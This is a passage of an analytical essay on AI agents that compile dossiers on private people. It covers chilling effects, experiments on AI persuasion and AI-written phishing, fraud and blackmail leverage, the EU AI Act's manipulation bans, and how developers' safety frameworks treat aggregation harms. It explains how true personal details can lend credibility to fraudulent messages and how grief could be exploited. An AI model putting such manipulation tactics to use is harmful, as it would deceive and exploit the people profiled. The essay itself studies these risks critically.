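CBS News quotes the intelligence panel's warning that people could misuse purchased data to "ruin reputations" and threaten individuals' safety. Even without being threatened, a judge or senator may treat an agency more gently if she knows it can easily find out about her debts or her son's drug conviction. Foreign intelligence services could learn the same things, because they can buy much of the same data. The panel counted this among the risks to national security.

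### Speech that never happens

People may also keep quiet because they expect the government to compile a dossier on them. The German census judges feared that people would stay away from protests for this reason. Schneier asserts, without giving figures, that people under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves.

The chilling effect of surveillance is hard to measure because posts that people decide not to write leave no trace. Researchers can instead compare web traffic before and after the public learns of a surveillance programme, as it did through Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. If people are afraid, visits to pages about terrorism should fall suddenly, while visits to pages on unrelated subjects should not. Comparing the two helps to rule out a general change in how people use the web.

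Even a clear fall in such traffic may have other explanations. Interest in terrorism follows the news, so visits may drop because coverage of an attack has declined. Page views also measure only reading, and someone who avoids a page about car bombs may still criticize the government freely.

An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose a page has 10,000 readers a month, including 200 activists, who have the most to fear from surveillance. If half of the activists stop visiting, traffic falls by only 1%, too little to notice among the usual ups and downs. A small measured effect on the whole public is therefore weak evidence that surveillance leaves activists undisturbed. It also cannot show that they have been silenced. Researchers would need to study activists directly, but those who fear surveillance may not want to take part.

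### The case for looking

The intelligence panel had no doubt that purchased data were useful, whether people or machines analysed them. Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said in an interview quoted by The Record that if the agency had collected some of this information by traditional methods, "we'd keep it in a safe". Phone locations could help police find a kidnapped child, and payments that look innocent separately could together reveal a foreign spy's network. Amodei also supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence.

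Defenders can also argue that a ban on government purchases would still let advertisers and foreign agencies see data that American investigators could not. That is a good argument for restricting sales of the data to everyone, but a weaker one for letting the government buy it, because the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest Pruitt or deport her neighbour.

The NSA's bulk collection cost billions of dollars, but Ball recalls that the agency struggled to show Congress any successes and could point only to an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. However, the agency could not analyse most of what it collected, so its record is weak evidence of what it could achieve with current AI. Supporters of mass analysis still have to show that searching everyone's data finds threats that searching a suspect's data would miss.

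The intelligence panel wanted agencies to keep buying data, but under tighter rules. It recommended that they first catalogue what they acquire and how they use it. Before a purchase, the panel said, agencies should consider whether they need the data for their mission, whether a less intrusive source would do, and whether they can filter out Americans' information before it enters their systems. It also recommended that more sensitive data require approval from more senior officials, and that agencies treat data bought in bulk as more sensitive than a small set.

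Most of these checks apply to one dataset at a time, when an agency acquires it, so they could miss what an official learns by combining several datasets later. The panel's proposal to audit how agencies use the data addresses this problem more directly, since an auditor could see that someone had asked for everything about 40 people who spoke at a meeting.

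## From knowing a person to manipulating them

A government can prosecute the people in its dossiers, but most others who hold a dossier need the person to cooperate, for example by buying something, voting a certain way or sending money. The company that rings Joan Pruitt about personal alarms when she has just come in from a dark path wants her to buy one, and everything it tells her about attacks on runners is true. It is not clear that such a call is manipulation, or that it works because the caller knows so much about her.

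### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. The alarm company persuades Pruitt if it gives her crime figures and time to think about them. If it threatened to post her running times online unless she bought an alarm, it would be coercing her, because she would have no acceptable alternative. If it invented an attack at the reservoir, it would be deceiving her.

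*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. Unlike a victim of coercion, the person doesn't know what is happening. Manipulation can involve lying but doesn't have to. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same three researchers, cites a report that Facebook let advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". An advertisement for skin cream could work on such a teenager without containing anything false. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation can cost people money, but they consider the damage to autonomy more serious, so the teenager would have a legitimate complaint even if the cream were good value.

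Benn and Lazar, in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, deny that manipulation has to be hidden. They define Automated Influence as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and then target them with messages or offers that shape their behaviour. On their account, an influencer manipulates someone if he changes her behaviour by undermining her ability to choose options that advance her goals, for example by preying on her emotions or a passing whim. Some manipulation does depend on hiding something, as when a casino has no clocks, but many human weaknesses can be exploited just as well in people who know about them.

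### A true and welcome message

Suppose Pruitt's father dies in March. An obituary lists her among his children, and in April she writes on the running forum that he taught her to fish at the reservoir. In May an agent working for a company that makes memorial benches connects the two and sends her a message. The agent tells her that the county now accepts benches on the reservoir path, that one costs $1,800, and that the inscription can have up to 60 characters. All of this is true. She is glad to hear it and orders a bench.

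Pruitt can see the message but doesn't know why she received it, so the influence is at least partly covert. It is less clear that the company exploited a weakness, since a neighbour who brings her soup also acts because he knows she is grieving. Grief gives her a reason to want a bench, and it may also make her worse at judging whether she can afford one. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the company manipulated her only if it relied on her poor judgement. The company may not know whether it did. If its software learned only that bereaved people buy more in the second month, nobody at the company decided whether to help her or exploit her.

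Benn and Lazar's condition focuses instead on her decision. If she would still have wanted the bench after a month's thought, the message did not undermine her ability to pursue her goals. But the company could write at two in the morning on her father's birthday and add, truthfully, that only two places are left. It would do so because it knows from its data that people in her position then order the most expensive model without asking anyone. That would be manipulation by their condition, even if the message began by explaining why it came at that hour, since the explanation would not make her any less tired or sad. A definition that requires secrecy would not count the message as manipulation once it included that explanation, so theirs seems better for dossiers.

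They still object to influence that conceals a fact that would have made it less effective, whether or not we call it manipulation. We can test the original message by adding a line: "We matched your father's obituary to your anonymous posts." Pruitt might well cancel her order. If she then bought the same bench from another company, she objected to being looked up, but her decision to buy a bench was sound. If she instead decided that she had never really wanted one, the message had bypassed her judgement.

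Benn and Lazar think manipulation is worse when it succeeds more often and when it leads people to choose much worse than they otherwise would have. A bench does little damage by either measure. In 2021, they also thought that targeted advertising rarely changed what any one person did, though its effects could add up across a population.

### Testing the claim that knowledge gives power

The usual worry about AI and manipulation rests on two premises:

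1. AI agents can find a person's vulnerabilities.
2. Knowing someone's vulnerabilities makes influence over that person much stronger.

Some volunteers found seriously damaging facts in their own dossiers, which is good evidence for the first premise. But a damaging fact is not quite the same as a vulnerability. For example, an obituary shows that Pruitt has lost her father, but not how grief affects her spending.

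To test the second premise, researchers need to give some persuaders information about the person, withhold it from others and keep everything else the same. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did this with 900 people. Each participant spent ten minutes debating a proposition, such as whether students should wear uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Half the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

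With the six facts, GPT-4 raised the odds of higher agreement with its side by 81% compared with a human opponent who had no facts. Without them, it raised the odds by 22%, which could have been chance. The ratio of these results (1.81/1.22) suggests the facts raised GPT-4's odds by about 48%. Human debaters gained nothing detectable from the same facts.

The evidence for this large effect is thin. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.04), and each version took part in only 150 debates. On the topics people felt most strongly about, even GPT-4 with the facts had no clear advantage over humans.

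Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much larger test, with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. They personalized the conversation in three ways: putting the participant's initial opinion and reasons into the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with personal data (including age, gender, ideology and party), and using a second model with access to those data to pick the most persuasive reply. On average, personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

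Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalizing the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence, rather than just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

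Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of movement. By that measure, knowing the person was equivalent to about one and a half extra claims.

The two results may be compatible. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at a time, which left little room for evidence, and choosing the right argument may matter more when there is space for only one. But the larger study is the better guide to the average effect. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, also found no significant advantage in appealing to people's values when an AI challenged the election fraud claims of 1,802 Republicans. One version of the AI tailored information to each person's claim, and another tailored its reply to the person's values. Both reduced belief in the claims, and neither did so significantly better than the other.

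Age and party are crude facts, and a manipulator might gain more from knowing how somebody feels at that moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. The chatbot received the measurements in two of the four, at first without the person's knowledge. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and in 12 of 46 without them.

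This is the best evidence here for the second premise, but it comes from 24 people and doesn't fully isolate the effect of knowing the person. When the chatbot received the measurements, it was also told to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. It then asked fewer questions, so it may have been more convincing because it sounded more confident. Giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate with the same instructions would show whether the person's own measurements made a difference.

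### Strong persuasion by strangers

AI can be very persuasive without knowing much about anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the elite debaters. In a separate test, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by seven.

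The experiment compared AI with humans, and its main design did not vary what the persuader knew about the other person, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that knowledge. The results suggest that AI's strength came instead from how much it wrote and how fast. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the human debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across groups, the number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

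Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9. That would be a problem for a campaign that wants votes next year, but not for a fraudster who needs a bank transfer today.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert influence over a longer period. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

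The result is reassuring about chatbots that slip politics into ordinary use, because most people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy. It doesn't show that secrecy weakens an argument, since the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open one could start immediately. It also doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the person. The covert chatbot argued against each user's existing view, but the researchers didn't compare it with one that knew more or less about the user.

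It is unclear whether an AI is more persuasive when it hides its intent to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories about as much when it announced that it would try to persuade them as when it did not. It did far worse when it had to argue without facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosure reduced persuasion on British policy issues. One version of the disclosure showed people the chatbot's instructions, which is a much stronger warning than a general announcement.

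So the second premise is weak for political argument. Knowing a few facts about the average person adds little to a case already full of evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that even AI's general persuasive power has not shown up outside experiments. But successful covert persuasion would be hard to spot, so the lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

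None of these experiments gave an AI a full dossier and let it look for a weakness. An average effect could also hide what such a search would find. If one person in 50 has a vulnerability that makes a tailored message 20 points more effective, and the other 49 are unaffected, the average gain is only 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues measured in 2025. The average is irrelevant to a manipulator who can identify that one person. There is no evidence that their result arose this way, but a test of personalization on the general public could not rule it out.

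### Credentials and threats

Fraud, impersonation and blackmail rely on facts that give leverage over one particular person, not on persuading anyone that a policy or a product is good. A fraudster uses a fact about Pruitt to convince her that he is somebody else, and a blackmailer uses one to threaten her. In both cases, the fact would be useless against her neighbour.

Private details work as credentials because strangers seldom know them. Suppose Pruitt receives a message that claims to come from the school and asks her to pay for an orchestra trip. It mentions that her husband drives the players on Tuesdays. Say that half of all such messages are genuine, that 80% of the genuine ones contain a detail like this, and that only 1% of the fraudulent ones do. The chance that this message is genuine is then

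0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

If agents let fraudsters include such a detail 80% of the time, the chance that the message is genuine falls to 50%, and the detail is no longer evidence either way. She would have been right to trust the message a few years ago, and the fraudster profits for as long as she keeps that habit.

A dossier can also show when a lie will be hard to check. Suppose it shows that a woman goes to a reservoir on Tuesday evenings. A caller who tells her husband that she has fallen there and needs money for treatment is most likely to be believed then, because she really is at the reservoir and may not answer her phone. The call is a deception even though everything in the dossier is true.

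Personalization has had much larger effects in phishing experiments than in experiments on political persuasion. Phishing uses fraudulent messages to try to get people to click a link or hand over a password. In 2024, Fred Heiding, Simon Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient got 54%, and so did emails from an AI tool that researched each person online and wrote the message by itself. If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, so the true gap between generic and tailored emails could plausibly be from 20 to 65 points. Even a 20-point gap is far larger than any effect of personalization in the political experiments.

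The generic emails differed from the tailored ones in wording as well as in what the sender knew, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. In 2025 Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters to send 108 older volunteers AI-written phishing emails aimed at older people in general rather than at each recipient, and about 11% fell for them. This hints that fluent writing alone may not explain the 54%, but the two tests used different volunteers and emails. Clicking a link also takes much less thought than making a bank transfer, so neither figure measures how many people would lose money.

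Blackmail is coercion rather than manipulation, because it works only if the victim understands the threat. It doesn't require a good argument or many facts. The volunteer whose dossier revealed an affair might be unpersuaded by 37 well-sourced claims about tax policy but still pay $2,000 to keep a spouse from learning of the affair. Errors elsewhere in the dossier would not protect the victim as long as the affair was real.

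The second premise is therefore much stronger for leverage than for persuasion. Blackmail requires information about the victim, whereas an AI arguing about tax can be nearly as persuasive to someone it knows nothing about.

### The European ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 5(1)(a), a practice is illegal if it meets all of these conditions:

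- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Telling the truth is no defence, because the Act lists "manipulative" and "deceptive" as alternatives. The technique need not be secret either, since the Act's preamble also covers techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist, which is close to Benn and Lazar's view. Under the same preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as those in advertising, are not manipulative in themselves if they comply with the law.

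The original message about the bench would be legal under this article. It gave Pruitt accurate information, and spending $1,800 on a bench she is glad to own is not a significant harm. The two-in-the-morning version comes closer to being prohibited, but the harm is probably still too small. A lender's agent could meet every condition of the prohibition by learning of her father's death, waiting for a night when she is posting about it, and offering her a ruinous loan to pay for the funeral, even with all the terms stated correctly.

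This would be difficult to prove, because a regulator would have to show that she would have refused the loan at another time, and the experiments suggest that a tailored message changes few people's decisions. The lender's own records might help. If its software had tested different hours and the tests showed that grieving people accept worse terms at night, the company would have measured the effect the regulator needs to prove.

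Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", if they materially distort behaviour and significant harm is likely. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it is easier to apply to a truthful message. But it doesn't list grief, and the preamble's examples of a social or economic situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, though they add that exploiting it may still fall under the first ban. Grief would presumably be treated the same way. A lender whose agent found that Pruitt was deep in debt would therefore face more legal risk than one whose agent found the obituary, even if the obituary made her an easier target.

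The bans also cover some kinds of leverage better than others. An AI system that impersonates the school to get money from her uses a deceptive technique, and could break the first ban if she lost enough. Blackmail fits the wording badly, because a victim who pays has made an informed decision between two bad options. Ordinary criminal law already forbids both, and someone who ignores it is unlikely to be deterred by the AI Act.

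## Do accuracy-centred safety framings miss these harms?

A lender can break the AI Act's ban on manipulation even if it tells a grieving woman nothing false. Many people who test AI systems check instead whether the outputs are true. An accuracy-centred framing treats false, miscalibrated or unequally accurate outputs as the main thing to measure and reduce.

People who focus on accuracy count the facts a model invents, such as the murders in ChatGPT's account of the Norwegian man. They count misidentifications, as when software matches a passer-by to someone else's mugshot, and compare error rates between groups. They also check calibration, meaning whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the statements it rates as 80% likely should be true.

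A common measure for such probabilities, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Joan Pruitt is alone by the reservoir on Tuesdays, so an agent that puts the chance at 60% scores 0.4², or 0.16, while one that puts it at 95% scores 0.05², or 0.0025. The second agent scores better, and its estimate would also be more useful to a stalker.

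The charge against the framing goes like this:

1. An accuracy-centred framing scores harm as distance from the truth, or as unequal error.
2. An aggregation harm can occur with no false output.
3. So the framing scores that harm at zero, and may reward the improvement that worsens it.

Anyone who uses accuracy as the only measure of harm will miss the harms that come from combining true facts. An engineer can reply that nobody relies on accuracy alone, and that an accuracy test isn't defective because it misses harms it wasn't designed to detect. Whether the criticism matters in practice therefore depends on how much harm better accuracy can do, and on whether the people who decide what to release consider anything else.

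### From 60% to 95%

Suppose an agent writes 100 statements about Pruitt, and each false one does one unit of harm on average, perhaps by putting off an employer. Raising the agent's accuracy from 60% to 95% cuts the number of false statements from 40 to 5, so the harm from errors falls from 40 units to 5.

A stranger who wants to find Pruitt alone needs three of the statements to be right: that the forum account is hers, that her family is out on Tuesdays from five to seven, and that her back gate is by the reservoir. If the agent's errors are independent and its accuracy is a, all three are right with probability a³. Raising accuracy from 60% to 95% therefore roughly quadruples the chance of exposure, from 22% to 86%.

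Let B be the harm that exposure does, in the same units. The expected harm from one dossier is

H(a) = 100(1 − a) + B × a³

| Harm if she is exposed (B) | Total at 60% accuracy | Total at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44.3 | 22.1 |
| 55 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
| 100 | 61.6 | 90.7 |

The total rises if B is more than about 55. Most people who learn where Pruitt runs will do nothing about it, so B must be averaged over everyone who might order the dossier. If one buyer in 1,000 would attack her and an attack counts as 50,000 units, B is 50 and the better agent does slightly less harm overall. If two in 1,000 would, B is 100 and the better agent does nearly 50% more harm. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the example cannot show whether more accurate profiling is worse on balance. That depends on B, which an accuracy score leaves out.

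The break-even point also depends on whether errors occur together. If they do, because the agent has either the right Joan Pruitt or the wrong one throughout, the chance of exposure is a, and the total rises only if B exceeds 100.

More people will probably also use a better agent. With B at 20, raising accuracy to 95% halves the harm per dossier, but total harm still rises if people order more than twice as many. The blackmailer in the threshold model has a reason to order more. If his scheme needs three correct facts, the better agent quadruples his chance of getting them about someone with a secret, so people who are only a quarter as likely to have a secret become worth searching for.

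Accuracy also doesn't measure how much an agent finds. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search and extra reasoning found about nine facts per person, while the same model inside the researchers' own agent found 70. In both cases, 92% of the facts were right. An evaluator who recorded only accuracy would rate the two as equally safe, although one produced about 65 correct facts per person and the other between eight and nine. Chen and colleagues define an attacker's success by the number, accuracy and sensitivity of the facts collected. By that definition, a developer who makes a profiling agent more accurate also makes it more effective for an attacker.

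### The argument over facial recognition

People argued about the same problem when facial recognition was new. In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Although the programs did not identify anyone, the finding also shaped the debate about identification.

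*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) recounts a test from the same year that did concern identification. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots. The software falsely matched 28 members, a disproportionate share of whom were people of colour. Amazon answered that police should accept only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence. The ACLU had used the default setting, and Amazon's own sales material had used 80% or 85%.

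The natural demand was for facial recognition systems that worked equally well on everyone. Companies can go a long way towards meeting it by training on more varied photographs and setting stricter thresholds. The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger wanted a ban instead. In a 2018 essay they called facial recognition the perfect tool for oppression. The harms they listed included the end of practical obscurity and the relentless enforcement of every law, both of which grow as the technology improves.

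The two camps were mostly talking about different mistakes. A false match may lead police to arrest an innocent person, while a missed match lets a woman walk past a camera at a protest without anyone learning she was there. A more accurate system usually makes fewer of both mistakes, so she is less likely to go to jail for somebody else's crime but more likely to appear on a list of protesters. If the system used to miss darker-skinned women most often, they lose the most anonymity when it stops missing them.

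*A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) makes the point as satire. A fictional company, Logan-Nolan Industries, turns old people into food. Its algorithm picks people who have few social connections and look over 60, and drones collect them. The researchers audit the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency. They find it plainly biased, since it selects 44.6% of cisgender white men but only 0.8% of Native American trans women. The company then gathers data on 3,000 more people and retrains the algorithm.

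After the audit, the algorithm selects between 41% and 57% of every group. It still selects 44.6% of white men, because the audit achieved equality by raising the rate for every other group. The average across the 30 groups in the paper's tables rises from 9% to 50%. The other reforms are in the same spirit, giving victims ten seconds to object and their relatives 30 days to appeal. In a mock discussion, Keyes and colleagues anticipate critics who complain that the audit treats every failure as an implementation problem and never addresses whether killing the elderly is wrong.

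*Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026) updates the joke for language models with a "pluralistically-aligned" version that can select its victims according to any set of human values.

*A Mulching Proposal* shows that equal accuracy across groups cannot justify what a system is for. Its satire works because no reader could defend the purpose of the system it describes. Compiling a dossier can sometimes be defended, since a reporter may use one to expose a corrupt minister. The paper therefore doesn't help in judging a system that has both good and bad uses, as AI agents usually do.

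### The case for worrying about errors

Raji and colleagues think critics of AI too readily assume that the products work. They borrow the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's advertising, such as a warning that an algorithm will know everything about us. One of their examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. People feared its psychological profiles of voters, but its product was barely better than chance at assigning the right personality scores.

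In some of their cases, errors in profiles harmed individuals, rather than accurate profiling. An automated report from the tenant-screening company RealPage gave Davone Jackson a false arrest record. He lost his chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. In Michigan, software falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud, and one of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later.

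Raji and colleagues also find that people who work on fairness pay too little attention to accuracy. For instance, audits of hiring software often check whether it selects candidates from different groups at similar rates, but rarely whether it can predict who will do the job well. If these audits are typical, measuring accuracy properly would be progress.

The paper's evidence shows that failures are varied and serious, but not how common they are. Its sample consists of 283 incidents, out of more than 800 reported, in which the technology had failed, so it excludes products that worked as intended. The paper is also from 2022, when it was reasonable to call many fears about AI premature. Profiling agents have since matched professional investigators, and critics who assume that such an agent works can now cite an experiment.

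Their best argument concerns the law. People have to weigh a working product's harms against its benefits, but there is no case for selling one that doesn't work. "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find," they write. American regulators can act against a company that makes misleading claims about its software, a buyer can sue under a warranty, and an injured person may be able to sue over a defective product.

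Aggregation harms are hard to deal with for the same reason. Jackson could point to a defect, but the dossier on Pruitt has none, and whoever bought it got what he paid for. Consumer law mostly protects customers, and Pruitt wasn't one. A regulator who wants to act for her has to weigh costs against benefits, a difficult argument that a defect would have let everyone avoid.

Errors also matter more in a mostly accurate dossier than their number suggests, because readers stop looking for them. As an invented example, suppose a landlord knows that a profiling service is 60% accurate, so 40 of every 100 statements are false. He checks what he intends to rely on, catches 36 of the false statements and acts on the other four. When the service reaches 95% accuracy, he stops checking and acts on all five false statements. The service now makes one-eighth as many errors, but they do slightly more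 damage. An accuracy score can therefore be a poor guide even to the harm that errors cause, and an evaluator would also need to know what readers do with the text.

### Inside the model and outside it

Privacy research also overlooks some of these harms, less because of how it treats accuracy than because it usually focuses on data that models memorize in training. Chen and colleagues object that this focus assumes the danger ends once a model has forgotten the data. They separate endogenous privacy risks, which come from training data, from exogenous ones, which come from a model's ability to find and connect public traces.

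A model that has never encountered Pruitt's name can still search for it. Researchers who test such a model for memorized data will correctly report that it passed. *Privacy in Personalized AI Is a System Property* (2026) makes a similar argument about assistants that learn about their users. Every component can pass its own privacy test while the whole system exposes someone, because the exposure comes from how the components work together over many interactions. The paper proposes audits that follow information inside the system and over time, as well as checking the final answers.

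An evaluator who tested Chen and colleagues' agent one request at a time would likewise have found only accurate summaries and sensible search terms.

### What the safety documents cover

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which many companies use as a checklist. It is broader than the accuracy-centred framing because it covers privacy as well as reliability and fairness, and the 2023 text recognizes that AI may infer private information about people. A 2024 supplement on generative AI comes close to defining an aggregation harm when it describes models that correctly infer sensitive facts by combining information from separate sources. NIST lets each organization decide how to measure this and what to do about the result.

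The international reports on AI safety, which more than 100 experts help to prepare, have addressed privacy harms. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), had sections on both privacy and products that don't work. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed AI's ability to infer private information among the ways it could help people abuse others' privacy, but added that researchers had found no evidence of explicit privacy violations using general-purpose AI.

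*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping privacy, bias, copyright and environmental effects. Only one of the eight remaining chapters on risk is about reliability. The others cover risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, which can all get worse as AI improves. So a focus on accuracy can't explain why privacy was dropped, since bias was dropped too. The decision is still awkward in retrospect, because cheap profiling by agents is a new capability and would seem to fit the narrower scope.

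Evidence of actual harm is thin, but there is more than in 2025. Chen and colleagues analysed 2,159 comments on a social media post about AI search tools that had compiled students' data without permission. Commenters described distress and doxing (publishing someone's details so that others can harass them), but nobody has checked these complaints. When the researchers reported such privacy problems to the platforms concerned, some didn't reply, two asked for details, and only one said it planned to act.

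Anthropic's usage policy forbids tracking people's location or communications without their consent, and its chief executive described aggregation precisely in his dispute with the Department of War. The company also runs tests using a set of conversations about tracking and surveillance, which it updated for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new methods of misuse.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model did worse than its predecessor, Opus 5, in longer conversations about tracking and surveillance. Anthropic released it anyway, perhaps because it judged the decline too small to matter or expected other safeguards to make up for it. For biological weapons, by contrast, Anthropic assigns each model a defined capability level, which helps determine which safeguards the model must have before release. Those evaluations are part of its Responsible Scaling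 Policy, which also covers AI that speeds up AI research and AI with dangerous aims of its own. Surveillance instead falls under the tests for Anthropic's ordinary usage policy.

Other documents from the company follow the same division. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revises the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, so anyone can use it, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic has not made a similar split to address the compiling of dossiers.

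OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 explicitly forbid customers to aggregate or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorization. This rule might still not cover Pruitt's case, because a race result and a rehearsal time are neither private nor sensitive. Someone who applied the rule to each fact separately would find no breach.

OpenAI also addressed aggregation before launching its deep research agent in February 2025. It explained in the system card that facts which reveal little on separate websites can do harm once the agent assembles them. It wrote new tests for requests about people, trained the model on them and added a blocklist. Developers therefore have not missed aggregation entirely. But OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the conditions for releasing its most capable models, tracked three categories in its April 2025 version: biological and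 chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

Google's policy on generative AI forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, which is a possible use of a dossier.

Google Research went further than the company's framework in *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, which came out of a workshop in New York in November 2025. The report adopts Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity as the standard for how agents should handle information, according to *Google이 공개한 AI 에이전트 프라이버시와 보안의 51가지 이슈에 대한 워크숍 보고서* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. The 116-page report lists 51 open problems and contains no measurements. It starts with the important problem of an agent that can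 access its user's email, calendar and payment methods, but Pruitt is profiled by an agent that someone else is using.

| | Does it name the harm? | Does it measure the harm? | Does the harm affect releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Yes, most clearly in the 2024 supplement | Leaves this to each organization | Has no power over them |
| International report, 2026 | Leaves privacy out of its scope | No | Makes no recommendations |
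| Anthropic | Yes, mainly as tracking and surveillance | Yes, in test conversations | Released Opus 5.5 despite a worse result |
| OpenAI | Yes, as aggregation | Yes, for deep research | Added protections to deep research, but its 2025 framework has no such category |
| Google | As tracking without consent, and in research | Research report gives no figures | Its 2025 framework has no such category |

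Companies and standards bodies name the harm fairly often and occasionally measure it, so they don't miss it entirely, but they seldom let it decide whether a model is released. Release frameworks focus on catastrophes rather than accuracy, and a dossier on one runner will never count as a catastrophe in the way that an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid would.

That reasoning has the same weakness as judging an investigation one step at a time. Volunteers in the dossier study thought 27% of their dossiers contained something seriously harmful. If an agent compiled dossiers on all 100,000 residents of Pruitt's town and the same share were harmful, 27,000 people would be at risk, but no single dossier would come near a company's threshold. Developers can fairly answer that most of those people would never suffer anything, and that a framework meant to prevent mass death shouldn't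 have to cover every other harm. But then some other process has to be able to hold up a release, and a worse score on a surveillance test did not hold up Opus 5.5.

### Measuring something other than truth

Part of the difficulty is that exposure, unlike accuracy, is hard to score because it has no agreed unit. A few organizations have tried to measure something closer to exposure. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes a Microsoft test in which a model inferred sensitive attributes, most often personality and country or region of origin, in response to 27% of prompts. When Microsoft added a standing instruction not to infer such attributes, the rate dropped to 0.4%.

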